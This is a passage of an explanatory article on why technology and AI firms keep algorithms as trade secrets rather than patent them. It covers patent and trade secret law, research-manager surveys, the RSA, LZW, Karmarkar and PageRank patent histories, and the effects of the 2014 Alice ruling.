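# Trade secrecy in place of algorithm patents: why technology firms began withholding research, and how well it has worked

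## How patents and trade secrets protect an algorithm

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for computing something, such as the ranking of search results or a compressed version of a film. In artificial intelligence (AI), the word also covers methods of training a model, which adjust the model's internal numbers using large amounts of data until it does a task well. A firm can earn a good deal from a better algorithm, but only while its rivals lack it, and copying it costs them very little once they know the steps.

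US law offers two main ways to keep that advantage. A patent lets a firm stop others from using its invention for a limited time, in return for publishing how the invention works. Alternatively, the firm can keep the invention secret and rely on trade secret law, which lets it sue people who steal or leak the information. Technology firms once patented algorithms, and AI firms also published many of theirs freely as research papers. Since 2023, the leading AI firms have kept their most valuable methods secret. A common explanation is that firms gave up algorithm patents because they could not enforce them. Judging that explanation requires knowing what each kind of protection demands of its owner.

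### The patent bargain

An inventor who wants a US patent files an application that explains the invention well enough for a skilled reader to reproduce it. The application ends with numbered claims, which define what others may not do. An examiner then checks that the invention is new, that it would not have been obvious to people in the field, and that it is the kind of thing a patent can cover, a condition called patent eligibility. The Supreme Court's 2014 Alice ruling made this last condition harder for software to meet.

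Section 154 of Title 35 of the U.S. Code, *Contents and term of patent; provisional rights*, gives a patent owner the right to exclude others from making, using or selling the invention. It does not grant permission to use the invention, which the owner could have used without a patent. For a process, such as a method of training a model, the right also covers products made by that process. The right starts on the day the patent issues and, for applications filed since June 1995, ends 20 years after the filing date.

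The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, even if it has not yet decided whether to grant the patent, so an applicant may disclose a method and then be refused a patent on it. An applicant who does not intend to file in countries that publish at 18 months can ask the USPTO not to publish the application, in which case the method becomes public only if the patent issues.

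In principle, the owner of an issued patent has strong legal protection. Sprankling, in *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, describes infringement as a strict liability offence, so a rival who independently developed the same method without seeing the patent still infringes. Courts also presume that the patent is valid. A defendant must prove invalidity by clear and convincing evidence, while the owner need only show that infringement is more likely than not.

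Under jury instructions from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee, there is infringement only if every limitation in a patent claim is present. Suppose a claim covers a training method with four steps: sort the data by difficulty, train on the easy part, score the results, then retrain on the failures. A rival who does the first three and then something quite different does not infringe that claim, although courts do extend claims slightly to cover a substitute step that amounts to the same thing. The owner therefore needs evidence of each step, which is hard to get because all four happen inside the rival's computers.

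### What makes information a trade secret

A trade secret requires no application, examination or fee. Most US states have adopted versions of the model Uniform Trade Secrets Act, and since 2016 a federal statute has let owners sue under very similar rules in federal court. Section 1839 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code (2021), *Definitions*, covers almost any business, scientific or technical information, including methods, programs and code. The information must have economic value because competitors do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means, and its owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret.

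Neither condition is very demanding. The information need only give an advantage that is "more than trivial", according to a standard legal reference work quoted by Sprankling. To decide whether a firm took reasonable measures, courts ask whether its precautions made sense given their cost and the value of the information. Firms typically point to confidentiality agreements, passwords and limits on which employees can open which files. Jeanne Fromer's *Machines as the New Oompa-Loompas* (2019) argues that this leniency has an economic purpose, because firms that can count on the law need to spend less on guarding their secrets themselves.

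The owner of a trade secret can sue for misappropriation, which means getting, using or disclosing the secret by improper means or in breach of a duty to keep it confidential. The federal statute lists theft, bribery, misrepresentation and espionage as examples of improper means. Some courts have gone further than those examples suggest. Fromer cites a case in which a federal appeals court held that photographing a half-built factory from the air was improper, although flying over it was otherwise legal.

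The federal trade secret statute allows others to learn a secret through independent discovery or reverse engineering. Independent discovery means finding the same thing by one's own work. Reverse engineering can mean buying a product and studying it until one understands how its maker produced it. According to the American Bar Association's *Reverse Engineering* (2017), every state's trade secret law also permits reverse engineering, even where the product contains proprietary information. Anyone who learns the secret in either way can use it or publish it, and publication ends the protection for everyone. Secrets can also leak when employees change jobs, because the law lets them take general knowledge and skill with them, though not specific confidential information. One court that Fromer quotes reasoned that any other rule would require departing employees to forget what they know.

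Trade secrets are fragile, but their protection has no fixed end, so a secret that nobody rediscovers could outlast any patent. Sprankling suspects that AI will shorten the life of many secrets, because it may make information "readily ascertainable" by piecing together scattered public references that no human would have had the patience to assemble. That seems plausible for customer lists and price data, Sprankling's own examples, but less obvious for a training method that has left no public traces. Courts have not settled whether using AI to uncover a rival's secret would itself count as improper.

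### Algorithms on a firm's own servers

For most of the history of commercial software, secrecy was a poor option. Firms sold programs as object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, and kept secret the source code that programmers write. But a skilled programmer could work backwards from the object code to an approximation of the source code. Fromer recounts how firms tried to prevent this by banning reverse engineering in their licences.

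Cloud computing made software much harder to reverse-engineer. When a program runs on the provider's own machines, a customer sees little beyond the interface, the inputs and the outputs. Fromer argued that machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program improves by finding patterns in data, makes secrecy easier still. The most valuable parts of such a system are its training data and the resulting model, and the company can keep both in-house. The finished software does not contain the data, and the model is too complex for anyone to work back from it to the data. Fromer noted, however, that researchers had reconstructed certain models by sending them queries and studying the answers.

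Fromer concluded that secrets of this kind could last indefinitely, because rivals could not reverse engineer them or, in practice, discover them independently. The claim about independent discovery is stronger for data than for methods. Few firms can gather the records of a billion users, but a rival with good researchers and enough computers might come up with the same training technique.

A firm that hides its algorithm from competitors also hides any infringement from patent owners. Two chatbots may give equally good answers because their makers used the same patented method or because they used different methods that work equally well, and the answers alone will rarely show which. A US court can order the defendant to hand over internal documents once a lawsuit is under way, but the patent owner first needs enough facts to make the accusation plausible.

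Copyright gives an algorithm little protection because it covers a program's code as written. As Jin points out in a law-journal note on machine learning, a competitor can avoid infringement by implementing the same algorithm in different code. Courts have sometimes extended the protection to a program's structure, much as they protect the plot of a novel. But they exclude anything written in a particular way for efficiency, and that includes much of what makes an algorithm valuable. Jin wanted patents on computational methods to become the main protection for machine learning, partly because they would leave firms freer to share data. But such a patent is of little use to an owner who cannot tell whether anyone is infringing it.

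### What research managers reported before modern AI

In 1974 the Supreme Court's opinion in *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron*, which Jin quotes, called the possibility that an inventor with a patentable invention would rely on trade secret law "remote indeed." Surveys of the people who make this choice suggested otherwise, well before anyone was training large AI models.

*Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) surveyed 650 research managers in 130 lines of US manufacturing business. The managers rated, from 1 ("not at all effective") to 7 ("very effective"), how well various means protected the competitive advantage of a new product and a new process (a way of making something).

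| Means of protection | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time over rivals | 5.11 | 5.41 |
| Cutting costs through early production experience | 5.02 | 5.09 |
| Sales or service efforts | 4.55 | 5.59 |
| Secrecy | 4.31 | 3.57 |
| Patents to prevent copying | 3.52 | 4.33 |
| Patents to earn royalties | 3.31 | 3.75 |

Lead time, the period when a firm can use a method before rivals have it or an equally good one, scored higher than patents for both products and processes. Secrecy scored higher than patents only for processes. Levin and colleagues thought this was because a firm can keep a process inside the factory, but wants customers to see and handle a new product, which competitors can also buy. A method of training AI models is a process in this sense. A chatbot that runs on its maker's servers is a product, but customers cannot take it apart, so its inner workings are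 about as easy to hide as a process.

Ratings differed widely between industries. Drug makers rated product patents 6.5, while computer makers rated them 3.4 and process patents 3.3. Levin and colleagues attributed the success of patents in chemicals to the clarity of the evidence, since it is easy to check whether two molecules are identical but much harder to decide whether two components of a complicated system do the same work in substantially the same way. Algorithms surely belong with the complicated systems. Managers rated competitors' ability to "invent around" process patents legally as the greatest limit on their value, at 5.49. The amount of information disclosed in patent documents scored 4.19.

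Secrets also leaked, mostly by lawful means. Managers rated independent research as the most effective way to learn about a rival's process, ahead of reverse engineering and hiring the rival's staff. In 84 of 129 lines of business, the typical estimate was that a competitor would need between one and three years to duplicate a major unpatented process. In only 22 was the estimate a year or less.

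*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000), by Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh, reports a later survey that found patents in an even weaker position. In 1994, 1,478 US manufacturing research laboratories estimated the share of their innovations for which each means of protection had been effective. For products, the average was about 51% for secrecy, 53% for lead time and 35% for patents. For processes, it was about 51% for secrecy, 38% for lead time and 23% for patents. Secrecy had overtaken patents for products too, although the size of the change is uncertain because the two surveys asked different questions.

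Both surveys measured opinion and covered manufacturers rather than software firms. Levin and colleagues also left out companies that weren't publicly traded, and acknowledged that a small start-up may value patents more because a patent can be its most saleable asset. Even so, these results make it hard to argue that a preference for secrecy began with AI or with any court ruling on software. Firms still kept applying for patents, often for reasons other than preventing copying. In the semiconductor industry, for example, newcomers built up defensive patents, which firms hold to deter or answer lawsuits, so that established companies would agree to trade licences.

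### A worked comparison

Either a patent or secrecy can be the better choice. In an example with invented figures, a firm has a new training method worth $10 million a month for as long as rivals lack it, and it expects a rival to find the method after 12 months. Keeping the secret is worth 12 × $10 million, or $120 million.

If the firm patents the method instead, it could earn $500 million in licence fees, provided that it detects others using the method and the patent holds up in court. It estimates a 20% chance of detecting use and a 40% chance of surviving a challenge, so the expected income is $500 million × 0.2 × 0.4, or $40 million. This is less than the $120 million the secret is worth, so the firm keeps the secret. If the method left visible traces in the finished product, raising the chance of detection to 90%, the patent would be worth $500 million × 0.9 × 0.4, or $180 million,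 and the firm should file. The two options are worth the same at a detection rate of 60%.

With detection at 20%, even a patent certain to survive every challenge would bring in only $100 million, less than the secret would, so the firm would choose secrecy however strong the patent was. How long the secret lasts also matters. In the 90% case, secrecy would earn the firm as much as a patent if it could stay ahead for 18 months instead of 12.

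The calculation leaves out legal costs and ignores that licence fees may arrive over many years. It also ignores that a firm can patent one part of a system and keep another part secret. No company publishes its own estimates of these quantities, but the histories of particular algorithms can supply rough ones if we examine, for each one, what the firm protected, how long the protection lasted, how it failed, and who gained or lost as a result.

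## Four early algorithm patents and what became of them

Four early patents on famous algorithms had very different outcomes, and two brought in licence fees for years. The four covered a planning method, an encryption method, a compression method and Google's original ranking formula. The fees suggest that firms did not give up algorithm patents simply because they could not enforce them, since in that case the early patents should have earned very little. Inventors obtained all four while US courts were making software steadily easier to patent.

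### US law from Benson to State Street

In *Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972), the Supreme Court rejected a patent on a method for converting numbers from one binary notation to another. The method had no practical use outside a computer, and the Court reasoned that patenting it would amount to patenting its underlying mathematical formula. In *Parker v. Flook* (1978), the Court rejected a patent on a method for updating alarm limits in a chemical process, because its only new element was a formula.

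In *Diamond v. Diehr* (1981), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that an industrial process could still qualify for a patent if one of its steps was a calculation. The invention was a process for curing rubber in which a computer kept measuring the temperature inside the mould, recalculated the curing time from a well-known equation and opened the press at the right moment. In *State Street Bank v. Signature Financial Group* (1998), the federal appeals court that hears patent cases accepted a system that only calculated share prices for a group of investment funds, because the calculation gave a "useful, concrete and tangible result". That generous test lasted about ten years, and the *Alice* ruling of 2014 tightened the law much further.

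Applicants who wanted to patent an algorithm had good reason to present it as a machine or an industrial process. The patent on RSA encryption is titled "Cryptographic Communications System And Method", and the one on LZW compression covers an "Apparatus and Method". For patents already in force in June 1995, the term was 17 years from grant or 20 years from filing, whichever was longer.

| Algorithm | Patent owner | Filed | Granted | End of US term |
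|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA encryption | MIT | December 1977 | September 1983 | September 2000 |
| LZW compression | Sperry, later Unisys | June 1983 | December 1985 | June 2003 |
| Karmarkar's method | AT&T | April 1985 | May 1988 | May 2005 |
| PageRank | Stanford University | January 1998 | September 2001 | January 2018 |

### Karmarkar's linear programming method

Linear programming finds the best way to use limited resources when the cost and all the limits are simple sums. An airline might use it to find the cheapest assignment of crews that covers every flight. Geometrically, the permitted plans form a many-sided solid with one flat face for each limit, and at least one corner is always a best plan. The standard technique, George Dantzig's simplex method of 1947, moves along the surface from corner to corner, improving the plan as it goes. This is usually fast, but the number of corners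 can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and in the worst case the method visits a large share of them.

In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar of AT&T Bell Laboratories announced a method that cuts through the inside of the solid:

1. Choose a permitted plan somewhere in the interior.
2. Rescale the solid so that this plan sits near its centre, roughly equally far from all the faces.
3. Move in the direction that reduces the cost fastest, stopping short of the surface.
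4. Undo the rescaling and repeat from the new plan.

Without the rescaling, the algorithm could take only a tiny step from a plan already close to a face. Karmarkar proved that the work required grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, a much better guarantee than the simplex method has.

AT&T declared Karmarkar's work proprietary, according to *Margaret Wright* (2014), a Simons Foundation profile of a researcher who was then at Stanford. Karmarkar claimed that his algorithm was very fast but would not release some details of the implementation or the data for the test problems, as Saltzman recalled in *Square root algorithm patent* (1994). Dantzig then invited Karmarkar to Stanford, where Karmarkar wrote down equations that reminded Wright and four colleagues of the barrier method, a 1960s approach that most specialists considered obsolete.

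A barrier method also stays inside the solid, but it does so by adding a penalty to the cost. If x₁ to xₙ are the amounts in the plan, none of which may fall below zero, the computer minimises

cost − μ × (ln x₁ + ln x₂ + … + ln xₙ).

The logarithm of a number falls steeply as the number nears zero, so the penalty becomes very large for any plan close to a face. The computer then shrinks μ towards zero, which weakens the penalty and lets the plan approach the best corner. Anthony Fiacco and Garth McCormick had set out the theory in a prize-winning book in 1968. Wright's group showed that, with suitable choices of μ, Karmarkar's method was a special case of theirs. Wright presented the result in 1985, about a year after Karmarkar's paper.

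By then outsiders had the central idea, but not all of AT&T's engineering. Each step of the method requires solving a huge set of equations, and the engineering challenge was to take advantage of most of the coefficients being zero. Karmarkar and several co-authors published their way of doing this in 1989. Saltzman noted that the underlying techniques came from engineering research over the previous decade and were already public.

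AT&T had meanwhile applied for a patent in April 1985. Many of the claims in the patent, Karmarkar's *Methods and apparatus for efficient resource allocation*, set out the rescaling formula in detail, but the last two are far broader. Claim 36 covers any linear programming method for allocating physical resources that rescales the space of permitted plans so that a step starts "substantially at the center".

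Once it had the patent, AT&T launched KORBX, which combined the software with an eight-processor computer. Tech Monitor put the price at $8.5 million, including less than $2 million for the computer, while Saltzman gave $8.9 million. In tests that Cheng, Houck and colleagues published in *The AT&T KORBX System* in 1989, an academic simplex program took more than four hours to solve one large problem. KORBX took 18 minutes on a single processor of the same machine, but was slightly slower on one of the smaller problems. Its users included the US Air Force's Military Airlift Command and some commercial airlines, but Saltzman reported that AT&T had sold only two systems at the original price, and he suspected that the company had made a substantial loss. AT&T later offered the software alone for between tens and hundreds of thousands of dollars.

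KORBX may have sold poorly partly because it soon had cheaper competitors. David Shanno and two fellow academics wrote a rival program, OB1, and in the autumn of 1989 presented a comparison that did not favour KORBX. They gave the code to researchers and sold it to industry through a small company, XMP. As Shanno recounted in *Who Invented the Interior-Point Method?* (2012), AT&T then wrote telling them not to market the program, saying it owned the patent on all such algorithms. Shanno thought this ridiculous, since the 1968 book had a whole chapter on interior-point algorithms. But their lawyer warned that a challenge would be expensive, and they accepted a licence. IBM, which also sold a competing program, had a cross-licensing agreement with AT&T that covered the patent.

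The XMP licence proved unworkable, and Shanno's group closed the company. They joined the software firm CPLEX and wrote a new program, which they were careful to call a "barrier" method rather than an "interior-point" one. To Shanno's knowledge, AT&T never tried to enforce the patent again.

The change of name probably wouldn't have helped in court, because a patent claim covers steps, whatever they are called. Saltzman wondered whether the 1985 result might help AT&T, since anyone who used a barrier method was arguably using Karmarkar's method in another form. But the same argument would have weakened the patent, because a method that had been in print since 1968 was not new. A member of the KORBX team also told Shanno that the product didn't use Karmarkar's patented formula, but a simpler kind of rescaling that the Soviet mathematician I. I. Dikin had published in 1967. Claim 36 looks broad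 enough to cover Dikin's version, and if so it was probably invalid. AT&T needed a broad reading of its patent to stop competitors, but a court was less likely to uphold the patent on that reading than on a narrow one.

One contributor to the discussion that Saltzman collected had talked to people at Bell Labs and had "little doubt" that AT&T would have kept everything secret if it could not have patented the method. Saltzman thought that others would still have found a practical version eventually, because all the ingredients were public. Wright's group made the connection quickly, which supports that view, although they had seen some of Karmarkar's equations.

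### RSA encryption

The RSA algorithm lets people send secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers to get n, and publishes n and another number, e. The recipient also calculates a private number, d, which is easy only for someone who knows the two primes. A sender converts the message to a number m and calculates c = mᵉ mod n, the remainder after dividing mᵉ by n. The recipient recovers the message by calculating cᵈ mod n.

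With the small primes 3 and 11, n is 33, and e = 3 and d = 7 will work. To encrypt the message 4, the sender cubes it to get 64, then divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 31. To decrypt it, the recipient raises 31 to the seventh power and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4. In real use the primes have hundreds of digits, and the system's security depends on how hard it is to work them out from n.

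Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, devised essentially the same method as RSA encryption in 1973, but GCHQ kept it classified until 1997. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman discovered the method independently at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) four years after Cocks, in 1977, and MIT applied for a patent that December. Cocks's work did not invalidate the patent because it was not public knowledge. GCHQ was protecting national security rather than profits, so it may not have regarded this outcome as a loss, but a company in the same position would have seen a competitor patent its method.

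MIT's patent on the RSA algorithm claimed a communications system and a method for encoding and decoding messages with it. The patent issued on 20 September 1983, and MIT licensed it exclusively to the company later called RSA Security (RSA Security, 2000). Microsoft and IBM were among the company's customers, and Computerworld's *Clock Ticking on Key Encryption Patent* reported in 2000 that ready-made encryption tool kits still brought in about 30% of its revenue. According to Pinsent Masons' *encryption patent is released two weeks early*, the technology was in around 90% of products sold with encryption, and the licensees included the makers of the Netscape and Internet Explorer browsers.

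The patent also kept competitors out. Baltimore Technologies, a Dublin firm, said RSA Security's licensing agreements had prevented it from marketing its own tool kit in the United States, according to IT World Canada's *RSA encryption patent released*. Analysts told the same outlet that some smaller firms could not afford the fees. Europe had no equivalent patent because the inventors had published the method before filing. US law allowed them to file up to a year after publication, but most other countries' laws did not.

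American developers could avoid RSA by using a different public-key method, but Stanford University held a patent on the main alternative, Diffie-Hellman, until 1997. After that patent expired, Diffie-Hellman helped the email encryption program PGP end its dependence on RSA, according to a Stanford student project on the RSA patent.

RSA Security gave up its patent rights on 6 September 2000, two weeks before they would have expired. IBM told Computerworld that it was happy with the tool kit it already had, and Microsoft had no plans to stop licensing. This suggests that some of RSA Security's revenue came from well-made software rather than from the patent. Still, for 17 years the patent gave one company control of the US market for a widely used algorithm.

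### LZW compression and the GIF format

LZW makes a file smaller by replacing repeated sequences with short codes, and it builds its list of codes as it goes. Suppose the file contains the letters ABABABA. The program writes A and then B, and adds the pairs AB and BA to its list. It then writes the next two letters as the single code for AB and adds ABA to the list. The last three letters need only the code for ABA, so the seven letters become four codes. A program that opens the file can rebuild the list from the codes.

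Terry Welch developed LZW, a method for compressing and decompressing data, at the computer maker Sperry, building on published work by Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv. Sperry applied for a patent on it in June 1983, and Welch described it in a computing magazine a year later. In 1987 the online service CompuServe adopted LZW for a new image format, GIF. According to Stanford's *LZW Compression & GIF*, another student project, CompuServe's programmers had seen the method in so many publications that they assumed anyone could use it. By the early 1990s GIF was one of the main image formats on the internet, and Sperry had become part of Unisys.

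Unisys (1995) said it had learned of LZW's role in GIF about two years earlier and had immediately opened negotiations. In June 1994 CompuServe agreed to pay 1% of the average selling price of its software, or about 11 cents a copy. More than 100 companies had already licensed LZW for other products. CompuServe told outside developers about the new terms on December 28, and the reaction was furious. Unisys responded that it would charge only for commercial software and would not pursue unlicensed GIF programs sold before 1995.

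Within a week of the announcement, a group of programmers had started on a replacement. O'Reilly's *History of the Portable Network Graphics Format* dates the first draft of the format, soon named PNG, to 4 January 1995. PNG uses a compression method called deflate, which derives from a different Lempel and Ziv algorithm and compressed images about 10% better than LZW in an early test. The designers froze the specification in early March, and the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, formally recommended it in October 1996.

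Persuading people to switch took much longer. The two leading browsers did not support PNG directly until late 1997, and then only in part. Website owners could not switch to a format that their visitors' browsers could not read. In early 1996 Netscape had also added support for animated GIFs, which PNG could not replace, and O'Reilly thought this probably did more than anything else to keep GIF in use. So although PNG was free and technically better, it did little to stop Unisys from collecting fees.

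Unisys had less success when it turned from software makers to websites. In 1999 it asked some site owners for a one-time payment of $5,000 if their images might have come from unlicensed software. Its chief patent counsel admitted to Internet News, in *Unisys Changes GIF Licensing Policy*, that the company could not tell which program had produced a given image, and said it was concentrating on larger sites. It demanded $3.8 million from the weather forecaster AccuWeather, which refused and changed to another format. Even this patent was hard to enforce when the dispute was over whether licensed software had made a file, although anyone could see that the file was a GIF.

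The US patent expired in June 2003, and its counterparts in Europe, Canada and Japan expired a year later. Out-Law wrote at the time that PNG had never become as popular as GIF.

### PageRank and Google's secret signals

Larry Page devised PageRank as a graduate student at Stanford and developed it into a search engine with Sergey Brin. It scores a web page by the links it receives, giving more weight to links from pages that themselves score highly. For a web of N pages, the formula is

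score of a page = (1 − d)/N + d × (sum, over every page that links to it, of that page's score ÷ its number of outgoing links).

The constant d is usually 0.85. A page with a score of 0.3 and three outgoing links therefore contributes 0.85 × 0.3 ÷ 3, or 0.085, to each page it links to. Because each score depends on other scores, the computer starts with equal scores for all pages and repeats the calculation until the scores settle. The patent claimed the general idea of scoring documents by the scores of the documents that link to them.

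Stanford owned the PageRank patent and licensed it to Google. Their amended licence (Google and Stanford, 2003) made Google's right exclusive in internet search until September 2011, ten years after the patent issued. Stanford received annual payments of undisclosed size and a stake in the company, acquired when investors valued it at $8 million. It later sold 1.8 million shares for $336 million, according to Krieger's *Stanford Earns $336 Million Off Google Stock*. In *35 Years of Technologies That Made a Difference* (2005), Stanford's Office of Technology Licensing called PageRank by far the most lucrative invention it had licensed, and recalled that existing search companies had dismissed it. Most of the $336 million reflects Google's later success as a business, so it is not a good measure of the patent's market price.

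No lawsuit over PageRank against a rival search engine is known. Other search companies could rank pages by links in other ways. Jon Kleinberg, working at IBM at about the same time, had proposed separate scores for good sources and for pages that point to them. Robin Li, who later co-founded the Chinese search company Baidu, had designed a link-based ranking system before Page filed for his patent. If a competitor had copied PageRank exactly, Google would have struggled to show it from the order of the results alone. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google PageRank Becoming Non Exclusive, At Least The Original Patent Document* (2010) drew attention to the coming end of Google's exclusive rights in 2011, but Google remained dominant long afterward.

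By then Google depended on much more than PageRank. Under the licence, Google had to guard Stanford's original source code at least as carefully as its own, but it owned any improvements it made. It kept most of those improvements secret, including the signals it used to rank pages. Website owners were so eager to know these signals that a consulting industry, search engine optimisation, grew up to guess them.

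Some of the guessing ended in May 2024, when Rand Fishkin, a former search consultant, published an account of internal Google documents. According to SparkToro's *An Anonymous Source Shared Thousands of Leaked Google Search API Documents* (2024), the documents had been on the code-sharing site GitHub from 27 March to 7 May. They filled more than 2,500 pages and listed 14,014 attributes, or kinds of data that Google's search systems could store. Several concerned how often users clicked on a result and how long they stayed, although Google's representatives had denied for years that it used clicks to rank pages. A Google executive had already testified about one click-based system, NavBoost, in the US government's antitrust case against the company.

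Google confirmed that the documents were authentic but warned that some might be out of date or incomplete. In an article on the leak, Gandhi compared them to a list of ingredients without the recipe, because they did not give the weight of each signal or prove that Google used all of them. Consultants learned which theories to take seriously. A rival search engine would have gained less, since it would still have lacked the weights and the records of billions of users' clicks. Even a large leak did not fully reveal the ranking system, much of which Google had protected for about 25 years, longer than a patent would have lasted.

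### Which patents their owners could enforce

The RSA and LZW patents were clearly enforceable, at least against companies that sold software. Both algorithms had become part of standards that let different companies' products work together. A browser that could not handle RSA could not connect securely to many websites, and one that could not read GIFs would have shown blank spaces in their place. A patent owner could buy a product and check whether it used the algorithm. A firm also could not easily switch to an equally good method if its customers' other software did not support it, as the slow adoption of PNG showed.

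Karmarkar's patent is harder to classify. AT&T could easily find out who was using similar methods, because Shanno's group presented its work at conferences and sold it openly. But customers only wanted a good plan quickly, so competitors could use any method that produced one, including an improved simplex program. The patent was also vulnerable because much of the idea was already in print. XMP took a licence from AT&T, but mainly because it could not afford to fight, and the patent seems to have had little effect on the market afterwards.

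Nobody tested the PageRank patent in court, but it would have been the hardest of the four to enforce because any infringement would have been hidden. The use of a training method for AI models is just as hard to detect, and competitors' products can work together without sharing one. The claim that firms could not enforce their patents is convincing for algorithms like these, but it is wrong as a general account of algorithm patents before 2014. Where the claim does hold, the difficulty was finding infringers rather than persuading a court that an algorithm deserved a patent.

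Secrecy had an uneven record too. It kept Karmarkar's central idea from other researchers for about a year and GCHQ's for about four, while Google's ranking system stayed largely hidden for decades. Karmarkar and Cocks had each found mathematics that a capable outsider could reach from published work. Google's system consisted of thousands of small choices, tuned on data that nobody else had, so no single insight would have let a competitor reconstruct it.

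## The 2014 Alice ruling and the weakening of software patents

After the generous *State Street* years, the Supreme Court began to tighten the rules in 2010, when it rejected a patent on a way of hedging against price changes in *Bilski v. Kappos*. It went much further in 2014 with *Alice v. CLS Bank*, which made many software patents harder to get and easier to defeat. If weak patents pushed technology firms into secrecy, *Alice* is the ruling most likely to have done it. However, the evidence that it made firms more secretive is much weaker than the evidence of its effect on patents, especially for AI.

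### The two-step test

Alice Corporation owned patents on a way of reducing settlement risk, the danger that only one party to a financial exchange will pay what it owes. CLS Bank, which runs a global network for currency transactions, sued in 2007 to have the patents declared invalid, and Alice countersued for infringement. The US Supreme Court's *Alice Corporation Pty. Ltd. v. CLS Bank International* (2014) reproduces a representative claim, which has four steps:

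1. An intermediary sets up a "shadow" copy of each party's account records.
2. At the start of the day, it gets the opening balances from the parties' banks.
3. It updates the shadow records with every transaction, and allows only those that the parties can cover.
4. At the end of the day, it instructs the banks to carry out the permitted transactions, which nobody can then reverse.

A trial judge held all of Alice's claims ineligible for a patent, but a divided panel of the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, reversed. When ten Federal Circuit judges reheard the case, seven rejected the method claims, and the ten split evenly on the claims to a computer system that carried out the method. In June 2014 the Supreme Court unanimously held all the claims ineligible.

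The Court's test has two steps. A judge first asks whether the claim is directed to a law of nature, a natural phenomenon or an abstract idea, none of which can be patented. If it is, the judge looks for an "inventive concept" in the rest of the claim, meaning an element or combination of elements that makes it significantly more than a patent on the idea itself. Alice's claim failed the first step because settling trades through an intermediary is a long-established business practice. It failed the second because the computer only kept accounts and sent instructions, which any computer could do.

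The system claims failed for the same reason. The Court said that eligibility would otherwise depend on how skilfully a lawyer had drafted the claim, so presenting an algorithm as a machine no longer offered much protection. But the Court also noted that Alice's method did not improve the computer or any other technology, implying that a claim to such an improvement might survive. The Court did not define "abstract idea", and left examiners and judges to work out the boundary case by case.

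A patent claim on the four-step training method imagined earlier, which starts with easy examples and ends by retraining the model on its failures, would probably fail the first step of the test. A teacher could follow the same plan with flashcards, and *Innovating under Uncertainty*, a legal analysis by Whalen and Zingg, lists comparing scores and updating a model among the steps that decision-makers have treated as merely organising information. Running the method on an ordinary computer would not make the claim pass the second step.

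Now suppose the computer also clears each example from its working memory once the model has mastered it, and the application explains why this halves the memory needed for training. If the firm adds that step to the claim, it can argue that it has improved the way the computer works. Its chances are better, but the patent is narrower, because a rival that leaves the mastered examples in memory does not infringe.

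### Rejections, invalidations and AI applications

Patent examiners applied the ruling quickly. *Adjusting to Alice* (Toole and Pairolero, 2020), a patent office study by two of its economists, covered 33 affected technology areas. In the 18 months after the ruling, examiners became 31% more likely to include an eligibility rejection in their first response to an application. Variation between examiners also rose by 26%, so results depended more on which examiner an applicant got.

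Many applicants had filed before they could have known about the new test. *Intellectual Property Protection Lost and Competition* (Acikalin, Caskurlu and colleagues, 2024) counts 33,734 applications that examiners rejected under *Alice* within three years of the ruling, about four-fifths of them filed before it. In one field, data processing for commerce, 36.2% of the applications filed in 2013 received such a rejection. Applicants can respond by amending their claims, so some of these inventions still received patents.

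Owners of existing patents also lost protection in court. *Does Alice Target Patent Trolls?* (Lemley and Zyontz, 2021) covers 808 court decisions on eligibility from July 2014 to June 2019, about 90% of which concerned software or information technology. Courts found a patent invalid in 63.1% of the decisions, definitively upheld a patent's eligibility in 26.9%, and said it was too early to decide in 16.2%. These figures add up to more than 100% because some decisions had mixed results. The Federal Circuit affirmed the lower court in 91% of the 162 appeals.

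These figures show that an owner who sued on a software patent faced a serious new risk. They don't mean that 63% of software patents were worthless, because defendants raise this challenge when a patent looks vulnerable. Lemley and Zyontz found that individual inventors and the companies they had started were the most likely to lose. Many supporters of *Alice* had hoped it would mainly hurt patent trolls, companies that make no products and earn money from patents they have bought.

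AI applications fared much worse after the ruling, but apparently only briefly. Whalen and Zingg examined records for 5,806 AI applications filed between 2008 and 2016. Of the 2014 filings that were initially rejected as ineligible, only 40% became patents, compared with about 80% in other years. The rate soon recovered for later filings. In 2016 Google even obtained a patent on dropout, a basic training technique that randomly switches off parts of a neural network so that it does not simply memorise its examples.

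The recovery does not prove that AI patents were as valuable as before. Applicants may have kept their success rate up by narrowing their claims or not filing doubtful applications, as Whalen and Zingg acknowledged. Their data also exclude applications that were still pending. But a firm with a new training method in 2016 had no reason to think it could not get a patent.

In January 2019, the USPTO gave examiners new guidance that made eligibility easier to establish. Toole and Pairolero found that a year later, the likelihood of an initial eligibility rejection in the affected areas had fallen by 25%, and variation between examiners by 44%. The USPTO concluded that the guidance had "largely reversed" the effects of *Alice* on examination. The guidance could not reverse those effects in litigation, because courts do not have to follow it.

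### How the ruling affected exposed firms

Acikalin and colleagues studied what happens to companies when patents weaken across a whole field at once. They trained a language model on the texts of applications rejected under *Alice* and of similar applications that had succeeded. They used it to estimate the chance that each of 642,678 patents granted before the ruling would fail if challenged. By these estimates, 111,420 of the patents, about 17%, were likely to fail.

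On a test set, the model was right about 80% of the time. That is a useful but modest improvement over predicting success for every application, which would have been right 67% of the time.

The authors next calculated each firm's exposure to the ruling:

exposure = sum over the firm's patents of (value of the patent × chance that it fails) ÷ the firm's annual sales.

A firm with $100 million in sales might hold two patents worth $10 million each, one with a 90% chance of failing and the other with a 10% chance. Its exposure would be ($9 million + $1 million) ÷ $100 million, or 0.1. As a check, each patent's importance was also measured by how often later patents cited it.

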